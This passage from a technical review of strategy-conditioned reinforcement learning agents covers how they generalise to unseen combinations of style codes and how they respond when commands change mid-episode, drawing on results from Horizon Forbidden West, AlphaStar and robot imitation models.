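where "int" means dropping any fraction. Starting from two codes with a maximum of 64, the sequence is 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 40, 61, 64. Because K grows by about half each time, roughly two thirds of the episodes after an increase still use familiar codes, except in the first few steps.

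When K is small, the agent gets more information about each code in every update. Achiam and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes per update, which is about 250 per code with four codes but only about 16 with 64. Sampling from all 64 codes from the start therefore makes each code's contribution to the update much noisier.

A simulated running robot mastered 64 codes substantially faster when the number of codes grew gradually than when it trained on all of them at once. The same method generally sped up and stabilised DIAYN and Variational Intrinsic Control, although not in the simplest environment, where the agent was a moving point. It also made results more consistent between training runs.

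It did not make the behaviours more diverse in any large or consistent way. The range of distances covered widened slightly for the running robot and narrowed slightly for a four-legged one. In the moving-point environment, the agent learned hundreds of codes that the classifier could distinguish, but Achiam and colleagues warn that it may just have split its existing behaviours into finer categories. A complex humanoid robot reached only 40 codes after 15,000 rounds of training, and its movements looked extremely unnatural.

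The 0.86 threshold can also hide a failure on a single code, because it applies to the average of the log probabilities over all codes. With 40 codes, the classifier could be certain about 39 and do no better than chance on the last, and the set of codes would still grow. For strategy codes with fixed meanings, a designer would do better to require a minimum adherence for each code, since a classifier can recognise behaviour that has nothing to do with the strategy the agent was told to play.

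With a separate minimum, one order that the agent cannot carry out would stop all later ones from entering training. The entropy rule in LCDSP avoids this by moving practice to other orders, but the agent may then never learn a hard order that was within its ability. A compromise would be to guarantee each order a fixed share of episodes once it enters training, divide the remaining episodes according to measured progress, and set a time limit after which new orders enter even if earlier ones are still below the minimum.

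## What happens when a user asks for a combination never seen in training?

Users will ask for codes that never came up in training, however carefully a designer samples them. An agent may combine two styles it has practised only separately, or it may follow one and drop the other. In the most detailed published test, on a single agent in Horizon Forbidden West, researchers requested a weapon and an element, such as fire, together. The agent followed both requests in 11 of 16 pairs.

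### Ways for a code to be unfamiliar

Suppose the football team trained with one dial, depth or pressing, at 0.5 or 1 while the other stayed at 0. A depth of 0.75 would lie between trained values, and 1.5 would lie beyond the trained range. Setting both dials to 1 would be a new combination, even though the team has practised each setting separately.

The network usually handles values between trained ones most easily, because it has trained on values either side of them, but the best behaviour can still change abruptly from one setting to the next, as in the earlier spear-fighting example. Beyond the trained range, training doesn't constrain how the network responds. In Gran Turismo, Capobianco and colleagues trained the agent on a wider range of some weights than they used in evaluation, to keep it from settling on an average policy that partly satisfied both zero and positive weights.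 A wider training range also keeps users' requests away from its edges.

New combinations are the hardest to cover because there are so many of them. Training 18 styles one at a time leaves 153 pairs and 816 triples untrained. If each style can be set to ten strengths, there are 180 settings with one active style and 15,300 with two.

An unfamiliar opponent is a separate problem from an unfamiliar code, because the agent can face a new opponent under a code it knows well. Capobianco and colleagues tested their agent against three kinds of machine that it had not met in training, including one that flies, which no training machine could do. It won 88–95% of these fights with an average adherence of 0.71–0.77. Its win rate fell from 75% against one Thunderjaw to 23% against two at once, but its adherence fell only from 0.77 to 0.69. These results show that the agent can follow familiar codes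 in new fights, but they don't show whether it can follow new codes.

### Bad generalisation or a better-paid choice

When an agent ignores half of a combined request, its network may have failed to generalise. It may have learned each strategy separately, such as defending deep and pressing, but respond to both codes together as if it had received only one.

The agent may also fail to blend two styles because its reward favours playing only one. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the first style and 0 on the second, written (10, 0), and another scores (0, 10). If the user gives each style a weight of 0.5, either policy is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A blend that scores (4, 4) is worth only 4, so a perfectly trained agent plays a single style instead. It would choose a blend that scores (6, 6), which is worth 6.

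No choice of weights makes the (4, 4) blend the best policy. With weight w on the first style and 1 − w on the second, the blend is always worth 4, while the single-style policies are worth 10w and 10(1 − w), the larger of which is never below 5. The (6, 6) blend is the best choice when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the policies that are best for some set of weights the convex hull. The (4, 4) blend lies outside it, although neither single-style policy beats the blend on both styles. A team could average (5, 5) over many matches by tossing a coin before each one and playing a single style throughout, but this wouldn't satisfy a coach who wanted both styles in the same match.

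A check that takes little compute can distinguish some cases of bad generalisation from a choice that the reward favours. The designer runs the policy under each single code and scores its behaviour with the combined reward. If either total is higher than the total under the combined code, the network has failed to find the best response, since it would have scored higher by acting as if the user had made only one request. If neither is higher, training a specialist on the pair may show whether a better blend exists.

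### Why the best achievable value is convex

The example follows a general rule for codes that set linear reward weights. If a policy scores v₁ on the first style and v₂ on the second, its value is

w v₁ + (1 − w) v₂

which is a straight line when plotted against w. The best achievable value at each w is the height of the highest line there. With only the two single-style policies, this makes a V shape, falling from 10 at w = 0 to 5 at w = 0.5 and rising back to 10 at w = 1. Adding the (6, 6) blend gives the V a flat floor at 6.

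A curve made from the highest of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. To see why, let m be the code halfway between codes u and v, and let π be the best policy for m. The value of π under m is the average of its values under u and v, and those cannot exceed the best achievable values V*(u) and V*(v). Therefore

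V*(m) ≤ ½ V*(u) + ½ V*(v)

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes this upper surface as piecewise linear and convex, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for the best value from every state. The argument also covers teams if π is the joint policy of all the players. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) adds that if each player has its own weights, the policies on the convex hull are good candidates for a compromise.

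Because of convexity, a value network can easily overestimate the value of mixed requests. If it has learned a value of 10 for each single style, linear interpolation also gives 10 for the halfway code, when the true value may be only 5 or 6.

Convexity also gives designers a way to test the agent. If a style earns a fixed bonus per unit, raising only that style's weight should never make the best policy deliver less of it, apart from ties. If the agent delivers less, the problem is in the network rather than the reward.

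### Two styles at once in Horizon Forbidden West

Capobianco and colleagues paired a weapon or traps with an element that the weapon or traps can deliver, which gave 16 pairs. In training, they drew all 18 weights independently in a tenth of episodes and activated at most one in the rest. They estimated a chance of about 10⁻¹⁶ that an independent draw would leave the 16 weights outside a given pair near zero, counting a tenth of each range as near zero. The agent therefore almost certainly never practised a pair on its own. But it did practise with both weights active alongside the 16 others, so the test was probably easier than it would have been for an agent trained on only one style at a time.

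Across the 16 pairs, the requested weapon or traps dealt the most damage in their group in 15, and the requested element did so in 12. In the other five cases, the request came second. Those cases were all in different pairs, so both requests came first in 11 pairs. The agent won 88–98% of its fights across the 16 pairs, so the unfamiliar codes did not stop it from fighting well.

This table gives average damage per battle for four of the pairs. An element counts only while the machine is in the matching state, such as burning or drenched by purgewater.

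| Pair | With the weapon or traps, both requested | With the weapon or traps, requested alone | In the element's state, both requested | In that state, weapon or traps alone | In that state, element alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blastsling and purgewater | 2,128 | 2,514 | 1,701 | 357 | 1,857 |
| Traps and purgewater | 1,622 | 2,285 | 764 | 200 | 1,857 |
| Boltblaster and shock | 1,615 | 2,045 | 242 | 33 | 888 |
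| Skykiller and fire | 1,049 | 2,527 | 1,934 | 103 | 2,053 |

When asked for the Blastsling and purgewater together, the agent delivers nearly as much of each style as when asked for that style alone. When asked for the Boltblaster and shock, it deals seven times as much damage to stunned machines as under the Boltblaster code alone, but only about a quarter as much as under the shock code alone. It deals twice as much to machines in the plasma state, which nobody requested, so shock counts as a failure in the test.

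The success count favors traps because their group contains only traps and the spear. When asked for traps and acid, the agent dealt 953 points of damage with traps and about 1,470 with its six weapons together, though traps still dealt more damage than any single weapon.

Skykiller and fire is the only pair in which the requested weapon came second, behind a bow called Carja's Bane. At full strength, the style rewards are 4.5 for each point of damage to a burning machine but only 0.3 for each point dealt with the Skykiller, so the agent has little incentive to follow the weapon request. It behaves much as it does when asked for fire alone, when the Skykiller deals 866 points of damage.

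The Boltblaster and shock pair looks more like bad generalisation. At full strength, the agent earns 30 for each point of damage with the Boltblaster and 3 for each point of damage to a stunned machine. At these rates, the damage in the table would earn about 49,200 per battle, while the agent's behaviour under the Boltblaster code alone would earn about 61,500. The agent would therefore earn more by ignoring the shock request.

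The same calculation gives one of the single codes a higher total in 15 of the 16 pairs, although the difference is sometimes only about 2%. It assumes that both weights were at the same share of their maximum, and it omits smaller parts of the style rewards, such as those for choosing the right ammunition. These could reverse the closest results. Even so, the agent probably doesn't respond to most pairs in the way that earns the most reward. This may help the user, because a network that averages two styles can produce a compromise that a perfectly trained agent would reject.

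### When the two requests conflict

When a user requests two weapons, damage dealt with one leaves less to deal with the other. Suppose a machine has 2,000 points of health and the user requests both the Boltblaster and the Skykiller at full strength. Using only the Boltblaster earns 60,000 in style reward, an even split earns 30,300, and using only the Skykiller earns 600. The agent should therefore use only the Boltblaster. If both weapons earned the same reward per point of damage, every split would earn the same total, and the agent would have no reason to prefer an even one.

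An element and a weapon can avoid this conflict because a single shot can count towards both, which makes a blend like (6, 6) possible. Capobianco and colleagues report that the agent favours the style that earns more reward when requests conflict, but they publish no figures for conflicting pairs. Their results cover 16 compatible pairs, about a tenth of the 153 possible, so they don't show how the agent would handle a randomly chosen pair.

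A designer who wants a compromise can change how the requests combine. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* replaces the weighted sum with the lowest of the scores. The single-style policies are then worth 0, and the (4, 4) blend is worth 4. But if the rule applies to average scores over many matches, the coin toss is worth 5 and beats the blend. To get both styles in every match, the designer would have to apply the rule to each match separately. That makes training harder, because the reward for one style then depends on how much of the other the team has already shown.

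### Why moving one dial does not test combinations

Sun and colleagues tested their five-a-side football team by changing one style parameter at a time and keeping the others at their baseline values. For each of four parameters, they tried 20 values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran 1,000 matches per value against opponents with random styles. Match statistics changed smoothly, almost in a straight line, and they take this as a sign that the policy generalises well. The result does show that intermediate settings have intermediate effects, which is useful to a coach who wants slightly more passing.

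But the sweeps never move two parameters together. Suppose x and y are two dials, both with a baseline of 0.5, and the number of times the team wins the ball near the opponents' goal is

10 + 4(x − 0.5) + 4(y − 0.5) − 16(x − 0.5)(y − 0.5)

With y at 0.5, the last term is zero, so raising x from 0 to 1 steadily increases the number from 8 to 12. Raising y with x at 0.5 has the same effect. But when both dials are at 1, the two orders cancel out and the number is back at its baseline of 10, which tests that move only one dial from the baseline can't reveal.

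The four sweeps cover 80 settings, whereas a full grid over the same four parameters would have 160,000. A designer could instead test each of the six pairs of parameters at its four combinations of high and low, which takes only 24 settings and would reveal the cancellation in the example.

Sun and colleagues' tests of tactics such as tiki-taka change several parameters at once, so they are better evidence about combinations than tests that change only one. But training also sampled combinations of parameters, so a stricter test would exclude a region from training, such as every code with both wide spacing and heavy passing, and then request codes from that region.

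### Codes that an agent has studied but never played

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) shows how an agent can struggle even with codes that were included in training. The paper's single simulated robots act under only the nominal code. Training then relabels half of the recorded steps with the rewards for other codes. Horizon's agent also learns from relabelled steps, but it acts under the whole range of codes.

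When given a different code, a simulated cheetah changed its running speed, a one-legged hopper its height and a humanoid its effort about as well as an agent that had practised under every code. Transfer between eight humanoid tasks was weaker. Even for the best pairs, the robot reached at most 40% of the optimal score on the new task without further training, and up to 90% after another 250,000 steps. Across alternative objectives, conditioned agents scored 0.58, against 0.26 for agents trained on a single task, and control weakened as the request moved further from the nominal task.

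Capobianco and colleagues cite this work as an example of poor generalisation to new rewards, but the failures have more than one possible cause. Some tasks put obstacles in the robot's way without giving it any information about them, so the unfamiliar setting may explain part of the shortfall. The robot had also learned from the rewards for the other tasks, so their codes were not entirely new. But it lacked practice at the behaviour, and Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that relabelling may not replace this.

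A combined request can fail for the same reason. An agent that has practised deep defending and high pressing separately may never have encountered the transition between them, when the press has failed and all five players must run back. Even a network that handles both codes perfectly would have to extrapolate from other situations to choose actions there.

### Giving each style its own input

Whether an agent can interpret a new combination depends on how the designer encodes the styles. If each combination has its own label, the label for "deep and pressing" means nothing to the agent until it has been used in training. If each style has its own number instead, the network can at least recognise both parts of the request.

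Nauman and colleagues gave the network the reward weights directly in some experiments. In others, the network looked up a learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 sets of weights. They found that both designs performed about as well as separate output branches. But the lists and branches exist only for sets of weights used in training, so this comparison cannot show which design works best on new ones.

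In Horizon, a weight of zero means "no preference", so a user who wants the agent to target a machine's canisters can leave the weapon weights at zero and let it use any weapon. If every style had to be either encouraged or discouraged, the user would also have to give an instruction about each weapon.

### Practising some of the pairs

The simulated humanoid trained by Capobianco and colleagues practised combinations of arm pose and step length directly. Each episode drew the two independently, so every pose occurred with the full range of lengths. The humanoid succeeded at each about 95% of the time, so if the failures were independent, it met both requests about 90% of the time. This is an easy case, though, because the arms and legs barely interfere with each other.

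With 18 styles, a designer has to choose which pairs to train on. If a tenth of episodes were divided equally among all 153 pairs, each pair would come up about once in 1,530 episodes. If that tenth were divided among only the 16 compatible pairs, each would come up once in 160.

Training on every pair would improve performance on those pairs but wouldn't show whether the agent can handle new ones. A designer could instead train on 12 of the compatible pairs and test on the other four, with each weapon and element in the test also appearing in some training pair, and compare the results with those of an agent trained without any pairs. If training on the 12 pairs improved performance on the other four, the designer could cover many combinations by training on only a few. Capobianco and colleagues do not report such a test.

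### Combining what the agent learned separately

Another approach is to keep a separate value estimate for each style and combine them when a request arrives. Averaging them is risky because each estimate assumes that the team will play only that style for the rest of the match. In the earlier example, averaging gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, although neither policy can earn more than 5 under the combined request.

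The successor features described earlier avoid this mistake, because they record how much of each style a given policy will deliver. The policy's value under any linear weights is then

w₁ × (future amount of style 1) + w₂ × (future amount of style 2)

The agent can calculate the value of each action under every policy it has learned, then take the action with the highest value under any of them. If the estimates are exact, it does at least as well as the best of those policies, even for weights it has never seen.

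The strength of the guarantee depends on which policies are in the set. With only (10, 0) and (0, 10), the guaranteed value for equal weights is 5, and the agent may not discover the (6, 6) blend. With all three policies, the set contains the best response to every choice of weights in the example. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) calls a finite set with this property a convex coverage set. The method is therefore most useful if training has already found the good blends. It also depends on linear weights, so it does not directly cover codes that set a target or threshold, such as a step length.

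In experiments, however, Nauman and colleagues found that two methods of this family did worse than their own when the training budget was small. This may be because these methods must predict several quantities accurately, while an ordinary value function predicts only one.

### Rejecting an unfamiliar code

A system could also detect an unfamiliar code and warn the user. This should be easier than detecting an unfamiliar game state, because the designer knows exactly how codes were sampled during training. Checking each number separately is not enough, because that would catch a depth of 1.5 but accept depth and pressing both at 1, even if that combination never appeared in training.

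Checking the probability of the whole code has the opposite fault, because it would reject all 16 pairs in Horizon, including the 11 where both requests took effect. Disagreement between separately trained policies isn't a reliable warning either, since the five Horizon policies chose different weapons even for familiar elemental styles.

It may be better for the designer to test combinations before offering them. Capobianco and colleagues ran 570 battles per style for each trained policy. Running 570 battles for each of the 153 pairs would take 87,210 battles for one policy, about one and a half times as many as their main evaluation of five policies. The designer could then offer only the pairs that reach a minimum adherence for both styles and a minimum win rate. The 816 triples would take about 465,000 battles, so the designer would probably have to test a sample and warn users about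 the rest.

If a request fails the check, the system could substitute the nearest code that passed, but it should notify the user. Otherwise, a coach who asks for deep defending and high pressing but sees only deep defending can't tell whether the system changed the request or the agents ignored part of it.

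## What happens when the command changes mid-episode?

A policy can be well trained on a code and still be unprepared to receive it mid-episode. If every training match has one fixed code, a football team receives "all-out attack" only in positions that an attacking team gets into. If a coach sends that order mid-match to a team that has been defending, the team has to attack from a position where it has little or no practice doing so. In Horizon Forbidden West, a single agent trained by reinforcement learning handled changes of weapon in under a second. Robots trained by imitation, however, often carried on with their old task when the command changed.

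### Familiar codes in unfamiliar states

Let d(s | z) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s when it follows code z for a whole episode. Training then presents the pair (s, z) with frequency

p(z) × d(s | z)

Suppose a defending team has all five players in its own penalty area 20% of the time, an attacking team does so 0.01% of the time, and the two codes are equally likely. The pair "penalty area, defend" then makes up 10% of training, and "penalty area, attack" makes up 0.005%. The team has had 2,000 times as much practice at defending from there as at breaking out, yet it will often need to break out when a coach switches it from defence to attack.

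If the code stays fixed throughout each training episode, the policy can also learn to ignore it after the start. A few seconds after kick-off, the players' positions reveal which strategy the team is playing, so the policy can read the code once and then continue the strategy that the positions suggest. Such a policy earns as much reward in training as one that keeps reading the code. It also scores perfectly in a table comparing requested and exhibited behaviour, because that table covers only episodes with a fixed code.

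*ASE* (2022), which uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield, describes how the character may respond to the code it receives at the start but ignore a later code and continue as before. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain a similar failure in robots that learn by imitation. Each demonstration shows one task from start to finish, so the training data never show how two instructions should lead to different actions in the same state.

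### Memory and commitments

Many policies, including AlphaStar's, have a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps, called the hidden state, from one decision to the next. After a switch, the hidden state still reflects play under the old code. If the code stayed fixed throughout each training episode, the policy was never trained on that hidden state together with the new code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Ghost Attractor Networks* that recurrent networks are slow to change between modes of behaviour, but this is a premise for their design, not a measured result.

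A 90 cm humanoid robot provides some evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, plotted the hidden states of a version that had learned to walk, vault and climb but had never practised switching between them. In front of an obstacle, its hidden state stayed among those typical of walking, and the robot kept walking or stepped on the spot. This fits the idea that memory kept the robot from switching, but the hidden state might simply have reflected what the robot was doing. Clearing the memory at each switch would test this directly. As a remedy, though, it would also make the agent forget useful facts, such as where it last saw the enemy.

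Some effects of the old strategy remain however well the agent responds to the new command. Suppose a StarCraft agent has spent 3,000 of its 4,000 minerals on ground troops when the user orders an air force. Even a perfect agent can spend only the remaining 1,000 on aircraft until more income arrives. An adherence score for the whole game would penalize the agent for following the earlier command, so the score should count only decisions made after the switch.

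AlphaStar's code makes switching strategies mid-game harder, because much of it is a list of the first 20 buildings and units. Ten minutes into a game, much of a new code would describe an opening the agent can no longer play. A code meant for switching would have to describe what to do next.

### Why keeping one code is costly

If a designer forbids command changes to avoid these problems, the user cannot react to the opponent. Suppose aircraft win 70% of games against opponents without air defences and 20% against the rest, ground troops win 50% against both, and half of all opponents lack air defences. Always choosing aircraft wins 45% of games, and always choosing ground troops wins 50%. A user could instead start with ground troops, scout, and switch to aircraft only against opponents without air defences. If switching late lowers the win rate of aircraft against those opponents from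 70% to 60%, this plan wins 55% of games overall. The advantage disappears if switching lowers that rate by 20 percentage points, so the value of a switch depends on how well the agent carries it out.

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise AlphaStar for responding too slowly to its opponent's strategy. They observe that in its published games against people, it rarely scouted effectively and lost easily to uncommon strategies such as an early attack with cannons. AlphaStar's training sampled a strategy code, or a blank in its place, once per game.

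ROA-Star adds a network that predicts what the opponent is hiding, such as how many units it has and which technologies it is researching. The agent receives this network's summary as an extra input. Every 30 seconds, it also earns a reward if its scouting has made the predictions more accurate. ROA-Star's developers trained their copy of AlphaStar for five days with and without these additions, then tested both versions against four opponents that each played a fixed strategy. Against one built around a ground unit called the Stalker, the win rate rose from 22% to 52% with the additions. Against the other three it rose by 6 to 10 points, which could be chance if each figure comes from about 100 games.

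These results show the value of responding to an opponent, but they don't show that fixed codes caused AlphaStar's slowness, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a lack of opponent modelling. In its ranked games against people, AlphaStar was given a blank code, so it had no commanded plan to follow. ROA-Star's main agent also still trains with at most one code per game. Drawing codes without regard to the opponent may have taught AlphaStar to finish a plan whatever it saw, but nobody has tested this.

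Huang and colleagues also found that an agent may not follow even a code that never changes. When they rewarded agents for a small edit distance to a build order that the main agent executed badly, the agents tended to build the common military units and skip the critical items, the partial obedience that edit distance seemed likely to allow. For agents assigned to such build orders, the researchers replaced edit distance with a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake, so an agent that skips the second of 20 items also loses the reward for the 18 after it.

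### How to measure a switch

The simplest measure is the delay between the new code and the new behaviour. The tester needs to decide in advance what counts as the new behaviour, for example that the defensive line stays for at least five seconds within 3 metres of its usual height under the new code. Without the five-second minimum, a defender who runs upfield after a loose ball could count as a successful switch.

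A team may adopt the new behaviour and still keep traces of the old one. If b is a measure of the old behaviour, the trace is

b(after switching to z′) − b(under z′ from the start)

Suppose an attacking team leaves two players on its own goal line 30% of the time after a switch, but only 5% of the time when it has attacked since kick-off. The trace of the earlier command is the difference between the two rates, 25 percentage points.

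The loss from a switch is harder to measure, because the old strategy may have left the team in a bad position. A fair comparison uses a competent policy that starts from the same state s:

loss = V*(s, z′) − V(s, z′, h)

Here V* is the best achievable value under the new code, V is the tested policy's value, and h is the policy's history. Since V* is unknown, the tester can train a specialist on z′, starting its episodes from states that other codes produced.

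The figures below, for a team that switches to attack when a goal down, show why the starting state matters.

| Team | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Attacked from kick-off | 55% |
| Specialist in attack, placed in the same state | 28% |
| Same policy, placed there with no memory of the match | 26% |
| Same policy, after a real switch | 20% |

The team switched to attacking mid-episode has a win rate 35 percentage points lower than the team that attacked from kick-off. Its position when the command changed accounts for 27 of those points, and its memory of the old strategy accounts for another 6.

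Chen, Tian and colleagues define a related measure for robots. They count the states from which the robot can complete whichever of two tasks it is given, and divide by the number of states from which it can complete at least one. The ratio depends only on the robot's current state, not on how it got there, so it would miss the effect of memory in the table. A state also lowers the ratio if the robot can complete one task from there but no policy could complete the other.

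Each run starts a robot model on one task, then changes the instruction to a different task partway through. With ten tasks, testing every switch from one task to another ten times takes 900 runs, and this is repeated for various switching times. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, MolmoAct 0.295 and π0.5 0.403, although all three models complete over 90% of the same tasks when the instruction stays fixed.

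### A quick change of weapon

The agent in Horizon Forbidden West trained with one code per episode, so it never practised changing codes mid-episode. Capobianco and colleagues tested every switch between the six weapon styles. The agent took 3.5 steps on average to change styles, or 0.7 seconds at five steps a second. Its average adherence and win rate were both close to 1, so it could have made little use of the old weapon, and a better policy could not win many more fights.

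These are averages over all pairs and enemies, so switching could still be slow for some pairs. The test also covers the easiest kind of switch, since an agent can put away one bow and draw another almost anywhere. Changing from traps to the spear means leaving a prepared position and running up to the machine. The researchers also recorded a fight in which the agent moved through several styles, including elemental ones, but one selected fight is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

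### Robots that keep to the old task

*DERAIL* (2026) tested five robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, by changing the instruction after 10 to 25 steps. The table shows how often each model completed the new task.

| Model | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| π0 | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
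| π0.5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% |

Every model does worse when the switch comes late. In one example, the robot is reaching for a bowl when the instruction changes to turning on the stove. It either completes the bowl task or drifts towards the bowl without completing anything. The researchers call this trajectory hijacking, and it can also pull the robot towards a task other than the old one or the new one.

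Before each switch took effect, the researchers discarded the model's planned actions and cleared its stored context, so explicit memory of the old instruction cannot explain these failures. The camera images are a more likely cause, because in the demonstrations a gripper close to a bowl was nearly always about to grasp it.

Their test with the instruction "remain still" supports this. They first gave it to the models in place of a task, and the models often carried on with recognisable tasks and sometimes completed them. When the researchers replaced the camera images with a constant average image, success fell almost to zero. They then trained a model on "remain still" and gave it that instruction in the middle of a task. The robot often failed to stop, and if its gripper was already near an object, it tended to go on and grasp it. An arm can stop in almost any position, so the robot was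 probably physically able to obey. But if it had practised remaining still only in its starting pose, doing so near an object would have been unfamiliar.

### Subtracting the old task

The same study found a way to improve the switch without further training. In many states, the action that the model predicts for the new instruction points only slightly away from the old task. The method exaggerates that difference:

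a = a_new + Σ_h (λ / d_h) × (a_new − a_h)

Here a_new is the action predicted for the new instruction, and a_h is the action predicted for a competing task h. The distance d_h is small when the gripper is close to the paths that demonstrations of h followed, so nearby tasks get a stronger correction. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the correction.

Suppose the robot would move 3 cm forward under the old instruction, and 3 cm forward and 1 cm left under the new one. With λ/d_h equal to 2, it moves 3 cm forward and 3 cm left, turning 45 degrees instead of 18. This method resembles guidance by contrast with a blank code, but it pushes the robot away from the old task specifically. Neither method has any effect when the two predictions it compares are identical.

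The table gives π0.5's success on LIBERO and on tasks built in a second simulator, CALVIN.

| Setting | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, switch at step 10 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| LIBERO, step 25 | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| CALVIN, steps 9–15 | 23.3% | 77.1% |
| CALVIN, steps 15–21 | 5.8% | 54.6% |
| CALVIN, steps 21–27 | 0.8% | 14.2% |

On a real robot arm that had to switch from one coloured block to another, the correction raised the π0 model's successes from 22 to 52 out of 80 trials. Computing each plan takes about 1.5 times as long with the correction, and the full method also needs a list of possible tasks and recorded paths for each. A simpler version subtracts only the old instruction's action, with a fixed weight. In the middle CALVIN setting, it raised π0's success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%, compared with 45.4% for the full method.

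### Why do the two results differ?

Neither study tests why the game agent switched so much more easily than the robots, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

Relabelling is a strong candidate explanation. For instance, it let Capobianco and colleagues train the agent on the traps code in states it had reached while using the spear, even though the code never changed during a training fight. The robots' demonstrations never paired a command with states reached under a different one.

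The game's styles may also be easier to reverse. All six weapons work from similar positions, so a state reached under one weapon code is probably common under the others. A robot that has grasped a bowl, however, must let go and back away before it can turn a knob. But this cannot explain all of the robots' failures. With the correction, π0.5 completed the new task in over half of the middle CALVIN trials, so the task must still have been possible in those. The failure to stay motionless also needs another explanation.

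The kind of training may matter too. The game agent lost style reward at every step in which it used the wrong weapon. An imitation policy copies the demonstrator's next move, which beside the bowl was nearly always to grasp it. But reinforcement learning alone does not seem to prevent the failure, since *ASE* describes it in a character that learns from rewards under fixed codes. That character was trained without relabelling, which fits the first hypothesis, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

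Capobianco and colleagues already trained agents without relabelling for their comparison of training methods, and these agents could be tested on mid-episode command changes. If they also change weapons in under a second, relabelling is not the main reason for the fast switch. Testing switches between traps, the spear and the removal of parts would show how much the result depends on choosing styles that are easy to reverse.

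### Practising the switch

The most direct remedy is to change codes during training episodes. *ASE* draws a code, keeps it for several steps, then draws another. The reward always depends on the current code, so a character that continues its old behaviour after a change earns less. If an episode lasts 300 steps and each code lasts 50, five of the six codes start from a state reached under the previous code.

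*ASE* also adds a penalty for each pair of codes z₁ and z₂:

( KL( π(· | s, z₁) ‖ π(· | s, z₂) ) / D(z₁, z₂) − 1 )²

D is the distance between the two codes, from 0 for identical codes to 1 for opposite ones. If the policy ignores its code, the KL divergence, which measures the difference in behaviour, is 0 and the penalty is 1 for every pair of codes. The penalty disappears when the KL divergence equals D. Training applies the penalty in whatever states the character visits, so it discourages the policy from using its code only at the start of an episode.

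Frequent changes to the order during training can teach an agent not to specialise. Suppose a specialised army is worth 1 if the order stands and 0.2 if it changes, while a mixed army is worth 0.8 either way. If the order changes with probability p, the specialised army is worth 1 − 0.8p on average, which beats the mixed army only if p is below 0.25. An agent trained on games where the order changes half the time will therefore learn to build the mixed army, even for a user who never changes the order. The designer should change the order in training about as often as users will, or tell the agent how long the current order will last.

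Chen, Li and colleagues give the clearest figures on the effect of practising transitions. Their robot learned to walk, climb and vault separately, and a single network then learned to imitate all these skills. The network then practised by reinforcement learning on courses that mixed open ground with obstacles. Some episodes began in front of an obstacle and others beyond it, so that the robot sometimes received the reward for crossing before it could cross unaided. It also kept practising each skill separately to avoid forgetting any.

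| Training | Switched and completed the skill |
|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground and separate skills | 0% |
| Walking on rough ground and separate skills | 33% |
| With transition practice, but no reward for natural movement | 51% |
| With transition practice and that reward | 98% |

Each figure comes from 100 simulated trials. The robot switches skills when it sees an obstacle while following a speed command, and no strategy code tells it to vault. The experiment therefore shows that a robot may not be able to combine separate skills without practice, but it doesn't show that practice makes a policy obey a new command. A smaller test examined obedience more directly. When the researchers told the robot to back away from an obstacle, it retreated instead of climbing.

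Agents trained by imitation need examples of switches, which Chen, Tian and colleagues generate. Their method looks for states in which the instruction has little effect on the robot's actions, picks a suitable state from a demonstration of another task, and uses a motion planner to connect the two. After training on these connections, the robot attempts more switches and trains on its own successes. In simulation, this raised success after a switch by 10 or 11 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). On a real robot in a kitchen, steerability was 2.2 times that of a policy trained only on human demonstrations. The method relies on dividing each task into reaching, carrying and placing. In football, there is no equally obvious way to compute the path from "park the bus" to "all-out attack".

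The subtraction method can also supply training examples. *DERAIL* trained π0.5 on switches that had succeeded with the correction, then tested it with the correction turned off. On early CALVIN switches, success rose from 23.3% to 57.1%, compared with 32.5% after training on the same number of the model's own successes. On later switches, which were absent from the new training data, success rose from 5.8% to 23.8%, compared with 8.3% after training on the model's own successes. Some of what the model learned about leaving the old task therefore carried over to these harder cases, though it still failed in about three quarters of them.

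### How long should a code last?

If commands change too quickly, even a responsive agent spends most of its time switching between strategies. The share of time spent switching is roughly the delay divided by how long each command lasts. With a delay of 3.5 steps, the Horizon agent would be switching half the time if its weapon command changed every 7 steps, and 10% of the time if it changed every 35 steps (7 seconds). A football team that needs 8 seconds to move up the pitch would have to keep each command for 80 seconds to reach the same 10%.

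No known experiment compares minimum holding times for strategy codes, but some results suggest that frequent changes can cause problems. *ASE* notes that a character's movements can become jittery when a second policy chooses the codes and changes them sharply from step to step. It addresses this with a reward for natural movement rather than a minimum holding time. The humanoid in *Light-Loco-Parkour* does worse when obstacles are close together. The coached team that Liu and colleagues trained did better with messages every four steps than with messages every two.

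A minimum time also delays urgent orders. A coach who sees an undefended goal cannot wait 80 seconds, and a person whose hand is under a robot arm needs it to stop immediately. Orders to stop should therefore be exempt from the minimum time, and should go through a separate control if the policy itself is unreliable. For other orders, the system should show that it has received the new code and when it will apply it. Otherwise, the user cannot tell a planned wait from a policy that has ignored the change. In a team, all players should change at the same moment so that teammates don't follow different codes.

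## Should an agent obey a command that it predicts will lose?

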